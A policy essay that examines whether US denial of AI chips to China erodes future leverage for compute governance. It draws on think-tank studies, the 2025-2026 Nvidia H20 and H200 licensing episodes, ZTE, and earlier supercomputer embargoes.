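# China's independent chip supply chain and the loss of leverage for future compute governance

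## How denying chips could weaken later control of AI

Compute governance means monitoring or limiting AI development through compute, the processing power that AI systems need for training and use. Most of this compute comes from AI chips, specialized processors that very few companies can make. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. Refusing a country access to a technology in this way is usually called denial.

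One objection to denying China chips is that it gives China a reason to make its own. China may end up with a domestic supply of AI chips, memory, chipmaking machines and software that Western governments could not cut off, monitor or attach conditions to. If those governments later wanted to restrain dangerous AI training through controls on chips or cloud computing, their rules would not reach Chinese developers.

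### Why governments can govern compute at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips, which are physical objects, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and can be shared without giving them up. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips from particular users, and inspectors can count chips and assess their capabilities. A small number of companies also dominate several steps of production. Because of these four properties, governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips, or build functions into chips that limit their use remotely. The paper lists decoupling, the growth of separate supply chains, among the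 risks of trying.

Only some of this depends on who makes the chip. If China has its own supply chain, Western governments lose the power to deny it chips, which they have only because the production steps concentrated in a few companies fall within their jurisdictions. Huawei's processors could still be counted, like those of Nvidia, the American market leader, but this would require Beijing's cooperation or good intelligence. Barath Harithas suggests in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that China could hide large computing clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use looks normal.

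### Who holds each step of the supply chain

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps in many countries, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Engineers first design the chip with specialised software. Khan reports that four American companies had about 90 per cent of the market for that software, and that American firms designed all the server-grade graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

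A factory, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and check the result. The older lithography method is DUV (deep ultraviolet) and the newer is EUV (extreme ultraviolet). According to Khan (2019), *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, only the Dutch company ASML made EUV machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the most advanced DUV machines. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. American and Japanese firms lead in most of the other equipment. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* puts the combined American, Dutch and Japanese share of the equipment market at over 90 per cent. Chipmaking equipment is a chokepoint,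 meaning a step with so few suppliers that they can block everyone downstream.

Nvidia owns no fabs. It sends its designs to a foundry, a fab that makes chips for other companies. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are also near the frontier, and China's best foundry, SMIC, is behind it. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data. South Korean and American companies long had a near monopoly on the underlying memory chips, though CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that China's share rose from almost nothing to 5 per cent in five years. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does much of this too. Developers program the chip through software such as Nvidia's CUDA platform.

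The finished chips go into data centres, which American and Chinese cloud companies dominate. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. About 2.7 million of China's chips would be models that foreign companies had modified for the Chinese market, so China's compute would still come largely from abroad.

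### What leverage is

Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by granting, conditioning or withdrawing something it needs. If a buyer can do work worth V with a supplier's chips and work worth A with its best alternative, the supplier's leverage is what the buyer would lose without access, V − A. It shrinks as the alternative improves.

Khan's 2021 brief allows a rough calculation of how much more a buyer pays for computing when denied newer chips. Engineers label each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, and 5 nm was then the newest. A buyer limited to chips older than the 45 nm generation would pay about 25 times as much for the same work as a buyer with 5 nm chips. The figure was 13 times for a buyer limited to chips older than 28 nm, five times for chips older than 16 nm, and less than twice for chips older than 5 nm. The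 supplier therefore loses most of its leverage well before the buyer catches up. The newest chips also keep improving, so the buyer has to keep improving its own just to stop the gap from growing.

The number of chips China has matters as much as their quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If China has that many to spare, it can make up for losing the B200s by spending more money and using more electricity. Otherwise, the model that would have been trained on the B200s goes untrained.

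A supplier that cuts off chips still has some leverage at first, because it can offer to resume sales. Khan, for example, proposed milder export controls in return for an end to China's chip subsidies. But such an offer is worth less to China as its own chips improve. The CSIS paper on the limits of controls observes that controls matter only while the United States and its allies have chip technology that China wants and needs.

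### The objection in five premises

The objection claims that denial today costs Western governments the means of governing Chinese AI tomorrow. It rests on five premises:

1. Denial makes China build substitutes faster than it otherwise would.
2. The substitutes become good enough and plentiful enough for advanced AI.
3. The substitutes need no input that the West can withhold.
4. Later tools for governing AI work only through such inputs.
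5. A safety-based compute regime (rules that limit or monitor large AI computations to prevent dangerous AI, whoever runs them) must reach Chinese development.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If China would have built its own chips at the same pace anyway, denial did not cause it to build them. If Chinese fabs still depend on Dutch machines or Japanese chemicals, Western governments still have supplies they could cut off. Premise 4 would fail if treaty inspections or China's own regulators could replace on-chip controls, and premise 5 would fail if the dangerous systems all came from somewhere else.

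Premise 4 applies to more than hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining compute thresholds for training, limits on who may run a model and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Together, these would be harder to evade than chip controls alone. But a Chinese developer with Chinese chips, a Chinese cloud and its own model would face none of these controls unless Beijing imposed them.

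Premise 2 is awkward for both sides. If China's substitute chips stay poor, denial is holding China back and has given up little leverage, but if they become good, denial has failed to hold China back and the leverage is gone too. People who disagree about denial often disagree about how good Chinese chips will be, and by when.

### Scharre's argument for keeping China dependent

Three months after the October 2022 controls began, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued against them in Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023). He thought they would backfire because they gave up a long-term hold over Chinese AI development and sped up China's drive to make its own chips. He saw them as carrying out a policy change that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had made that September, when he replaced the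 aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies with that of keeping as large a lead as possible. Scharre preferred to keep China dependent on American technology so that Washington could withhold it "when necessary", an option he thought was growing exponentially in value.

In *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (April 2023), Scharre explained how chip controls could weaken American leverage. In 2020, Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from advanced 5G chips, which it could do because the foreign fabs that made them used American technology. This crippled Huawei's 5G business around the world. The 2022 controls applied to all of China. Scharre expected foreign suppliers to remove American technology from their products so they could keep selling to China, which imports more than $400 billion of chips a year. He also expected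 Chinese cloud companies to switch to domestic suppliers because those were more reliable. The controls would automatically cover more chips over time, since chips improve while the legal threshold stays the same.

His alternative was to keep selling Chinese commercial companies chips that depend on American technology, but refuse sales for military uses or human rights abuses. He did not want to sell China the machines for making chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he called the restrictions on chipmaking tools and software the "linchpin" of the whole policy. He also thought that denying China chips would probably constrain the training of its most advanced models.

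The Huawei example supports Scharre's argument less than it seems to. By 2024, according to the same CSIS paper, Huawei was selling new products with advanced chips, and SMIC was reportedly making some of those chips. The United States had used its leverage against only one company, at a time it chose, and still set off the search for substitutes, so a government that saves its leverage for a crisis can probably use it only about once.

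### The earlier advice from CSET

Researchers at CSET had recommended much the same thing before the controls existed. In 2019 Khan proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restrict lithography machines, which would leave China dependent on imported chips for its high-end AI. Khan and Flynn wrote in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the purpose of exclusive control over the best chips was to let democracies deny them to particular users and for particular uses.

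Khan's 2021 brief recommended that allied governments first slow the building of Chinese fabs by controlling machines and materials. If that failed, they should target China's ability to design chips. Once China's dependence was secure, they should apply narrow controls to the chips themselves and "broadly permit" exports for peaceful commercial use. Machines were also a more practical target than chips. They fill rooms and damage easily, and the manufacturer's staff usually help install them, so they are hard to divert. Chips are easier to divert because they are small and companies make them by the million.

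The same brief proposes a form of AI governance that comes closer to this objection than anything in Scharre's articles. Exporters would report who bought AI chips, of which types and how many. Governments would then restrict buyers they found developing AI for military purposes, or so unsafely that it could start a race to the bottom. Cloud companies would vet customers making very large purchases. All of these measures assume that buyers have no other supplier. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, weighed deterring Beijing with a related "jet-engine strategy", which restricts tools and subsystems but not the final product.

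Governments did not follow CSET's plan, which was to control chipmaking machines tightly and leave chip sales open. From 2022 Washington barred sales of the best AI chips to all of China, while a large trade in the machines continued. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers kept increasing their Chinese revenue between 2016 and 2024, most likely because Chinese fabs were stockpiling before the next round of controls. Sales of equipment for older generations of chips remained legal. SMIC reached 7 nm production in 2022 with DUV machines, by printing each layer in several exposures. The record since 2022 is therefore poor evidence on whether CSET's plan would have kept China dependent.

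### The chip sellers' version

Others use the same vocabulary to make a business argument. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, points out that Nvidia dominated the Chinese market five years ago, and says that American companies are now losing revenue, market share and influence there while their former customers finance a rival. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a research institute whose supporters include corporations. ITIF's earlier *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) complained that the United States had given up both leverage it might need in response to Chinese armed aggression and years of Chinese revenue. *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, argues that other countries'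 reliance on American chips would give Washington lasting influence, as their reliance on the dollar does.

Chip sellers have a large commercial interest in the argument that sales to China preserve leverage. China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls, according to analysts cited in RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025). When Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, the company reported a $5.5 billion hit, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025). This interest does not make the argument false, but it affects which half of the argument gets attention. Sellers gain from every sale, whether or not anyone ever uses the resulting leverage. Scharre and Khan, however, consider sales to China worth having because someone is prepared to stop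 them. Similarly, the dollar gives Washington power partly because Washington does cut banks and governments off from it. A seller who opposed every cut-off would be protecting its market without preserving leverage over China.

### The case for denying chips anyway

Leverage achieves nothing unless it is used, and meanwhile every processor sold under Scharre's plan would train or run Chinese models for years. CNAS (2026) notes that chips wear out or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, which means that a later cut-off would take effect only gradually, as the chips already sold aged. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) describes the 2022 controls as a bet that impairing China now is worth more than keeping leverage for later. It considers the bet sound in the short term but much shakier in the long term, partly because firms in other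 countries would have a reason to fill the gap in supply.

Selling to civilians alone may not be possible either. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which favours a ban on all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, argues that China's policy of fusing military and civilian technology makes the distinction between civilian and military buyers practically meaningless. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues more narrowly that the licence conditions on the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip that Washington later allowed, are hard to audit once the chips are in China. Proposals for location verification, a technical check on where a chip is, address part of that problem.

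Defenders of denial dispute premise 1, arguing that China was seeking independence anyway. The CSIS study of toolmakers traces the policy to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set targets that included Chinese-made advanced DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Research spending at China's listed equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells, which Washington had not restricted, so open trade does not guarantee dependence.

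The same study has evidence for the other side. In April 2018 the United States stopped sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, which Chinese leaders treated as a turning point. The memory maker YMTC began stripping American technology from its supply chain in 2019, an effort that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC was not under significant American controls at the time, but acted because it feared future ones. The study concludes that controls increased China's desire for independence. It treats whether they sped up China's progress towards independence as a separate question, since later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise.

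YMTC's case is a problem for Scharre as well. If fear of a cut-off is enough to start the search for substitutes, keeping the threat in reserve does not prevent that search. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* concludes that China knows Washington could restrict chips at any time, that a pause does not change this expectation, and that Beijing will keep supporting its own industry. Premise 1 may still hold in a weaker form, since a company that fears a cut-off can still buy the better foreign chip while it is on sale. It is unsettled how much actual denial sped China up.

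Delaying China may also be valuable in itself. RAND argues that China can gather enough chips for a few priority projects, but that its limited total restricts how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they train at once and how widely they can deploy them. If training runs keep growing, the shortage will matter more. Harithas thinks China could already match the largest American clusters of early 2025, but expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 and sees controls as a way to raise that minimum beyond China's reach. Feith's *AI American Dream* estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* argues that whoever leads at the frontier will shape the rules and norms for AI, and that democracies should lead. Anthropic is an AI developer that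 competes with Chinese companies, so it too has a commercial interest. Chatham House doubts that denial achieves very much, because the Chinese company DeepSeek produced highly competitive models through more efficient methods.

Whether delay is worth more than leverage depends partly on when dangerous AI systems will arrive, which nobody knows. If they arrive within a few years, a compute lead during those years is worth more than leverage over China's chip supply in the 2030s. If they take decades, the leverage is worth more, provided it would have lasted that long.

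Beijing partly controls whether that last condition holds. Scharre's alternative requires a buyer willing to stay dependent, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require companies to buy Chinese chips alongside them. Castro, who opposes the controls, concedes that Chinese agencies and industry associations have in many cases resisted a return to American suppliers even where Washington has eased the rules.

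## The Nvidia H20 and H200: banned, allowed, then refused by Beijing

Premise 1 is that denying China chips makes it build substitutes faster than it otherwise would. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington cut off sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, and then approved sales of the much more powerful H200. If denial had driven Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers, easing the restrictions should have brought some of them back. Chinese companies did try to buy, but the Chinese government blocked most of the purchases.

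### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export rules. This stopped H20 sales to China. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

By then the Chinese government was the obstacle to sales. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, hidden functions that would let someone outside China locate the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no proof. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying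 the H20, and sales stayed small.

The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation is weak evidence of what its security officials believed. But American politicians were openly discussing such functions, and any plan to govern AI through functions built into exported chips gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chips.

### Washington approves the H200

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than the Blackwell chips that Washington still bars from China, but it is a strong chip for training AI models. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Chinese alternatives had yet to match it.

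The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to allow case-by-case review of H200 applications. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* lists conditions that include assurances about American supply and security, third-party testing, and protection against remote access by prohibited users. The government also takes 25 per cent, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes as a tariff charged when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

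By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If all ten had bought their full allowance, they would have received about a million chips.

### Beijing's import block

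Even with an American export licence, every Chinese purchase of H200s needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and for months the commission did not give it. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee on 14 July 2026 that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial".

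Beijing had already started to relent. Earlier that month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips. The chips were for training models, and buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not suffice. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, the running of finished models. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the plan as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up.

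The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Beijing wanted most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy to stay outside the mainland, and regulators directed buyers to Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong cannot power that many chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s had accumulated there, most of them in storage pending permission to enter the mainland. Each draws up to 700 watts, so running them all would take up to about 420 megawatts, before counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

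### How many chips $2.4 billion bought

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. It did not say how many chips it sold, but prices inside China allow a rough estimate. In late October a seller offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes found a university procurement notice from the same month that listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The table converts these prices at about 6.6 yuan to the dollar.

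| Price used | Dollars per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip server, October 2026 | about 114,000 | about 21,000 |
| Single card, October 2026 | about 66,000 | about 36,000 |
| Eight-chip server, a year earlier | about 38,000 | about 63,000 |

The two 2026 prices reflect scarcity, and much of the premium probably goes to middlemen. The price from a year earlier is probably closer to what Nvidia charges, but it is still too high because it covers the whole server and the dealer's margin. It probably also includes a premium for smuggling, since Washington still banned the H200 then. If Nvidia received between $24,000 and $38,000 per chip, it sold between 63,000 and 100,000 of them.

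This fits the Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. The total is far below the million that American licences might have allowed. It is at most half of Beijing's July ceiling, and one or two per cent of the 4.6 million AI chips that Harithas had projected for China by the end of 2025. At $38,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $23 billion, so most of them cannot have been in Nvidia's reported sales.

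The conditions in the American licences therefore applied to very few chips. If Washington had wanted to use H200 sales to learn how Chinese companies train their models, or to limit that training, the rules would have covered only the small part of China's compute that Beijing allowed H200s to supply.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast. The halt in shipments is more significant than the forecast, because in August Nvidia had also forecast no data-centre computing revenue from China and then sold $2.4 billion worth (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue from them*).

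Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is one plausible cause, and American politics is another. Huang had resigned the week before while facing allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). China was also a small customer by then, as the $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $108 billion Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. Since the cause is unknown, the halt should not count for or against premise 1. The import block is better evidence because it came first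 and was clearly Beijing's choice.

### Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia

In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is made for workstations and is weaker than the H200, but it complies with American export rules. At about $11,400 per card, the orders came to more than $35 billion.

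These orders probably overstate what the companies needed. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for, which gave buyers good reason to ask for far more than they needed. Even so, 5 to 10 per cent of three million is 150,000 to 300,000 cards, and nobody would choose these cards for a large data centre if better chips were freely on sale. The tripling of H200 server prices also suggests that Chinese buyers did not regard domestic chips as equivalent.

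These companies could do much more with Nvidia's chips than with the alternatives, so V − A in the earlier leverage formula was still large. But this gave Washington little leverage over Beijing. The companies would have borne most of the loss from going without H200s, but the planning agency decided whether to accept that loss, and it accepted most of it. A measure of leverage based on what buyers would pay can therefore overstate a supplier's influence over a government that controls the buyers.

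Beijing's refusal shows that the old market did not return when Washington stopped denying China these chips in 2025, but it is poor evidence of what Beijing would have done if denial had never begun. Beijing once let Nvidia hold 95 per cent of this market. By 2026, Chinese chips had improved enough to make a block tolerable, AI had become more important to the state, and Washington had shown that it would cut off supplies. If denial helped Chinese chipmakers improve, by giving them customers they would not otherwise have had, it also helped make the refusal possible.

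### ZTE and the argument over dates

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls of October 2022. The central government set up a $21 billion national chip fund in 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published the following year, aimed to replace imports with Chinese products in key industries. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that China's reaction to the 2022 controls looked muted because its real reaction had begun years earlier. A senior American official told CSIS researchers that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology was "already an eleven" before the controls.

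The study argues that China was already looking for other suppliers by the time the Biden administration took office, so the United States was already facing most of the drawbacks of denial and had little more to lose. On this view, premise 1 fails for the 2022 controls, and Washington's task was to make sure that China's search for independence failed.

The turning point in the study's account, however, came earlier, in April 2018, when the United States barred ZTE from buying American-designed chips. ZTE had illegally sold telecoms equipment containing American chips to Iran. It pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2017, then broke the terms of the settlement and made false statements to the US government. International telecoms standards specified many of the chips it could no longer buy, so ZTE had no substitute. Its production stopped, and within months a profitable, growing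 company was close to bankruptcy. Trump then rescued it at Xi's personal request.

The study cites evidence that the affair changed Chinese policy. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper began a series on 35 technologies that foreigners controlled and China could not easily replace, seven of them in semiconductors. That November a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told legislators that China must learn from the "disaster" and stop relying on imported core components. Chinese companies began stockpiling chips and machines far beyond their needs. In 2019 the state renewed the national chip fund with $35 billion, two-thirds more than the first round. Subsidies that had gone to the most profitable opportunities now went to replacing whatever foreign suppliers could cut off. A 2020 State Council document described importing equipment as something companies must do "temporarily".

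Some of this would have happened without the ZTE cut-off. The Chinese government had already spent $21 billion on chips and would probably have spent more anyway, and the study lists other pressures, including the trade war and the sanctions on Huawei. But without the cut-off, it is harder to explain why Chinese leaders began to treat self-sufficiency in chips as an urgent matter of national security, when before 2018 it had been one economic goal among many.

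The argument from dates therefore removes much of the blame from the 2022 controls, since someone deciding in 2022 could reasonably say that the damage was already done. It doesn't apply to the decisions of 2018 to 2020, or to a first cut-off of another country that still trusted its supplier. Even the ZTE order, which penalized one company for breaking the law and was far narrower than denying chips to all of China, alarmed the whole Chinese leadership.

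### What the controls did to buyers

The Chinese government's desire for independence was not enough to build a chip industry, because chipmakers also needed customers, and for decades they had trouble finding them at home. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* bases its case for premise 1 mainly on this lack of domestic demand. Officials had long pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. The state aimed for China to make 70 per cent of the chips it uses by 2025, but the actual figure was about 30 per cent, after an estimated $150 billion of public money.

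The controls gave companies that might lose their foreign suppliers a reason of their own to test Chinese products, report faults and place repeat orders. New chips and machines improve largely through this kind of use, which subsidies alone cannot produce. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI processors. At least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

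The same paper cites a forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. However, a ban on imports raises the domestic share even if domestic factories make no more chips. Suppose a country uses 1,000 chips a year, of which it makes 100. If a ban removes 800 of the 900 imports, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but the country still makes 100 chips and has far less compute. Premise 1 requires a rise in the number or quality of Chinese chips beyond what China would otherwise have achieved. Alibaba's deliveries are closer to evidence of such a rise, though they do not show how many chips it would have made in an open market.

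The figures for machines have a different weakness. According to the paper, the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older kinds of chips, which Chinese factories could still buy abroad. Fear of further controls may have led factories to replace even equipment that Washington had not restricted, in which case the controls sped up more substitution than Washington intended. Alternatively, Chinese toolmakers may have become competitive in simpler equipment, with plenty of state money behind them. The paper leans towards the first explanation. It also reports that the Chinese government directed companies to buy domestic equipment, which would have raised the domestic share even among buyers who did not fear new controls.

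The two CSIS papers appear to disagree about premise 1 mostly because one describes the Chinese state and the other describes the companies that would have to use Chinese chips. The state was committed to independence before 2022, but the companies were not. The controls probably made the companies much more willing to go along with the state's plan, while adding little to its own determination.

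### Why lifting a ban does not restore trust

With V and A as yearly values, a company gains V − A by choosing Nvidia's chips over Chinese ones. If it then loses access, it pays a cost C to switch: rewriting software, retraining engineers, and leaving data centres idle while it waits for new chips. With p as the chance of losing access in a given year, Nvidia is the better choice roughly when

V − A > p × C.

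If Nvidia's advantage is worth 30 and switching would cost 200, a buyer should stay with Nvidia as long as it puts the yearly chance of a cut-off below 15 per cent. Lifting a ban restores Nvidia's advantage, but it does much less to reduce the perceived risk of another cut-off, which depends on what the buyer expects Washington to do next. Within a few months in 2025, Washington blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them again for a fee. The reversal helped Chinese buyers, but it also reminded them that their supply depended on a decision in Washington. After Washington cut off ZTE in 2018, Trump restored its access within months, but Beijing still enlarged the chip fund and redirected its subsidies.

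The Chinese government also has reason to use a larger C than any one company. A cut-off would hit every Chinese user of Nvidia's chips at once, and each H200 sold in the meantime takes revenue and practical experience away from Chinese chipmakers. A purchase that is good for ByteDance can therefore be bad from the planning agency's point of view. The July plan fits this reasoning. Fewer than 200,000 H200s, used only for training, would ease a shortage, and a later cut-off would disrupt much less than if China had bought the million that American licences might have allowed.

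Washington could lower p by promising supply for many years and making the promise hard to break. But that would weaken its power to withdraw supply, which is the leverage Scharre wanted to keep. The threat of a cut-off only influences buyers who take it seriously, and those buyers look for substitutes, as YMTC did. A supplier can reduce this problem by stating narrow conditions for a cut-off and keeping to them, so that companies that avoid those conditions have little to fear. But the rules and prices changed often between 2018 and 2026, which gave Chinese companies little reason for such confidence.

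### No undenied China

It is not possible to measure directly how much denial sped China up, because there is no otherwise identical China that remained free to buy. The years before October 2022 are a poor substitute because they include the ZTE and Huawei cut-offs. The years before April 2018 avoid that problem, but the Chinese industry was much less developed then and demand for AI chips was much smaller, so nobody can say how far a trend from that period would have continued.

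The H20 and H200 cases come closest to an experiment in loosening export controls, because Washington lifted some restrictions while much else stayed the same. But it did so only after Chinese buyers had been through several cut-offs and Chinese companies had begun to make usable AI chips. It also continued to block sales of the newest chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines, so China still had reason to build its own. And because Beijing closed the market, nobody saw what Chinese companies would have bought if both governments had let them choose.

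## Earlier technology denials and whether the target built its own

Governments have also denied other technologies to buyers who then had years to respond. Outside the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, six such denials bear on the first three premises, five involving China and one involving India.

### Intel's processors and Tianhe-2

In February 2015 the United States added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. NUDT had built the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors, and according to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), officials believed that China used them for work on nuclear explosives. eWeek's *U.S. blocks Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers* reported that Intel had already applied for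 a licence to keep supplying the machines and that regulators turned it down.

Tianhe-2 was then the world's fastest computer, at 33.9 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) on Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of a huge set of linear equations. TOP500's *Uncle Sam shocks Intel with a ban on Xeon supercomputers in China* describes a plan to double the machine during 2015, again with Intel parts, to a theoretical peak of 110 petaflops.

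Sixteen months after the listing, China had a new fastest computer, Sunway TaihuLight, which reached 93 petaflops with a Chinese processor. The embargo does not appear to have prompted China to develop its own chip, since the same Chinese organisation had built a supercomputer with an earlier version of the processor in 2011. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the embargo had probably not changed TaihuLight's timetable either, because the machine was already due to get the new chip.

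After the refusal, NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace Intel's in Tianhe-2. According to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017), the upgraded machine was expected to be fully working by November 2017. The substitute therefore came about two years later than the Intel upgrade would have, with a peak about 15 per cent lower. Without the refusal, NUDT would presumably have kept buying from Intel, so in this case denial did produce a Chinese substitute.

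The denial also affected China's planning. In *International HPC Activities*, a September 2016 presentation, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra summed up the Chinese response as "Anything but from the US". China's five-year plan called for a machine about ten times as powerful as TaihuLight, without American chips. Yet Dongarra listed the American company AMD as a possible processor supplier for one of the three Chinese development efforts.

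### A Chinese processor on a foreign network

TaihuLight's processor came close to Intel's newest equivalent in raw speed, at 3.06 trillion operations a second against 3.46 trillion, but its memory was much slower. To run at full speed, the Chinese chip had to perform 22 operations on each byte it fetched, while Intel's needed about seven. TaihuLight achieved 74 per cent of its theoretical peak on Linpack but only 0.3 per cent on HPCG, a benchmark that moves far more data. Existing programs ran poorly until programmers rewrote them. One climate model grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000, with ten people working on it. The whole project cost about $280 million, including the building and software.

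Mellanox, an Israeli company with a large American business, announced that the machine used its networking products (insideHPC, *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World’s Fastest Supercomputer*, 2016). TOP500's *China spills details on exascale prototypes* also names Mellanox's InfiniBand as the basis of the network that joined the processors, although Feldman described that network as homegrown. A later prototype from the same Chinese group used a Chinese network chip.

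The processor also depended on foreign technology. According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, SMIC made it with a 28 nm process, and SMIC's fabs ran on foreign machines. China had replaced an American chip design but still relied on foreign suppliers to make and connect the chips.

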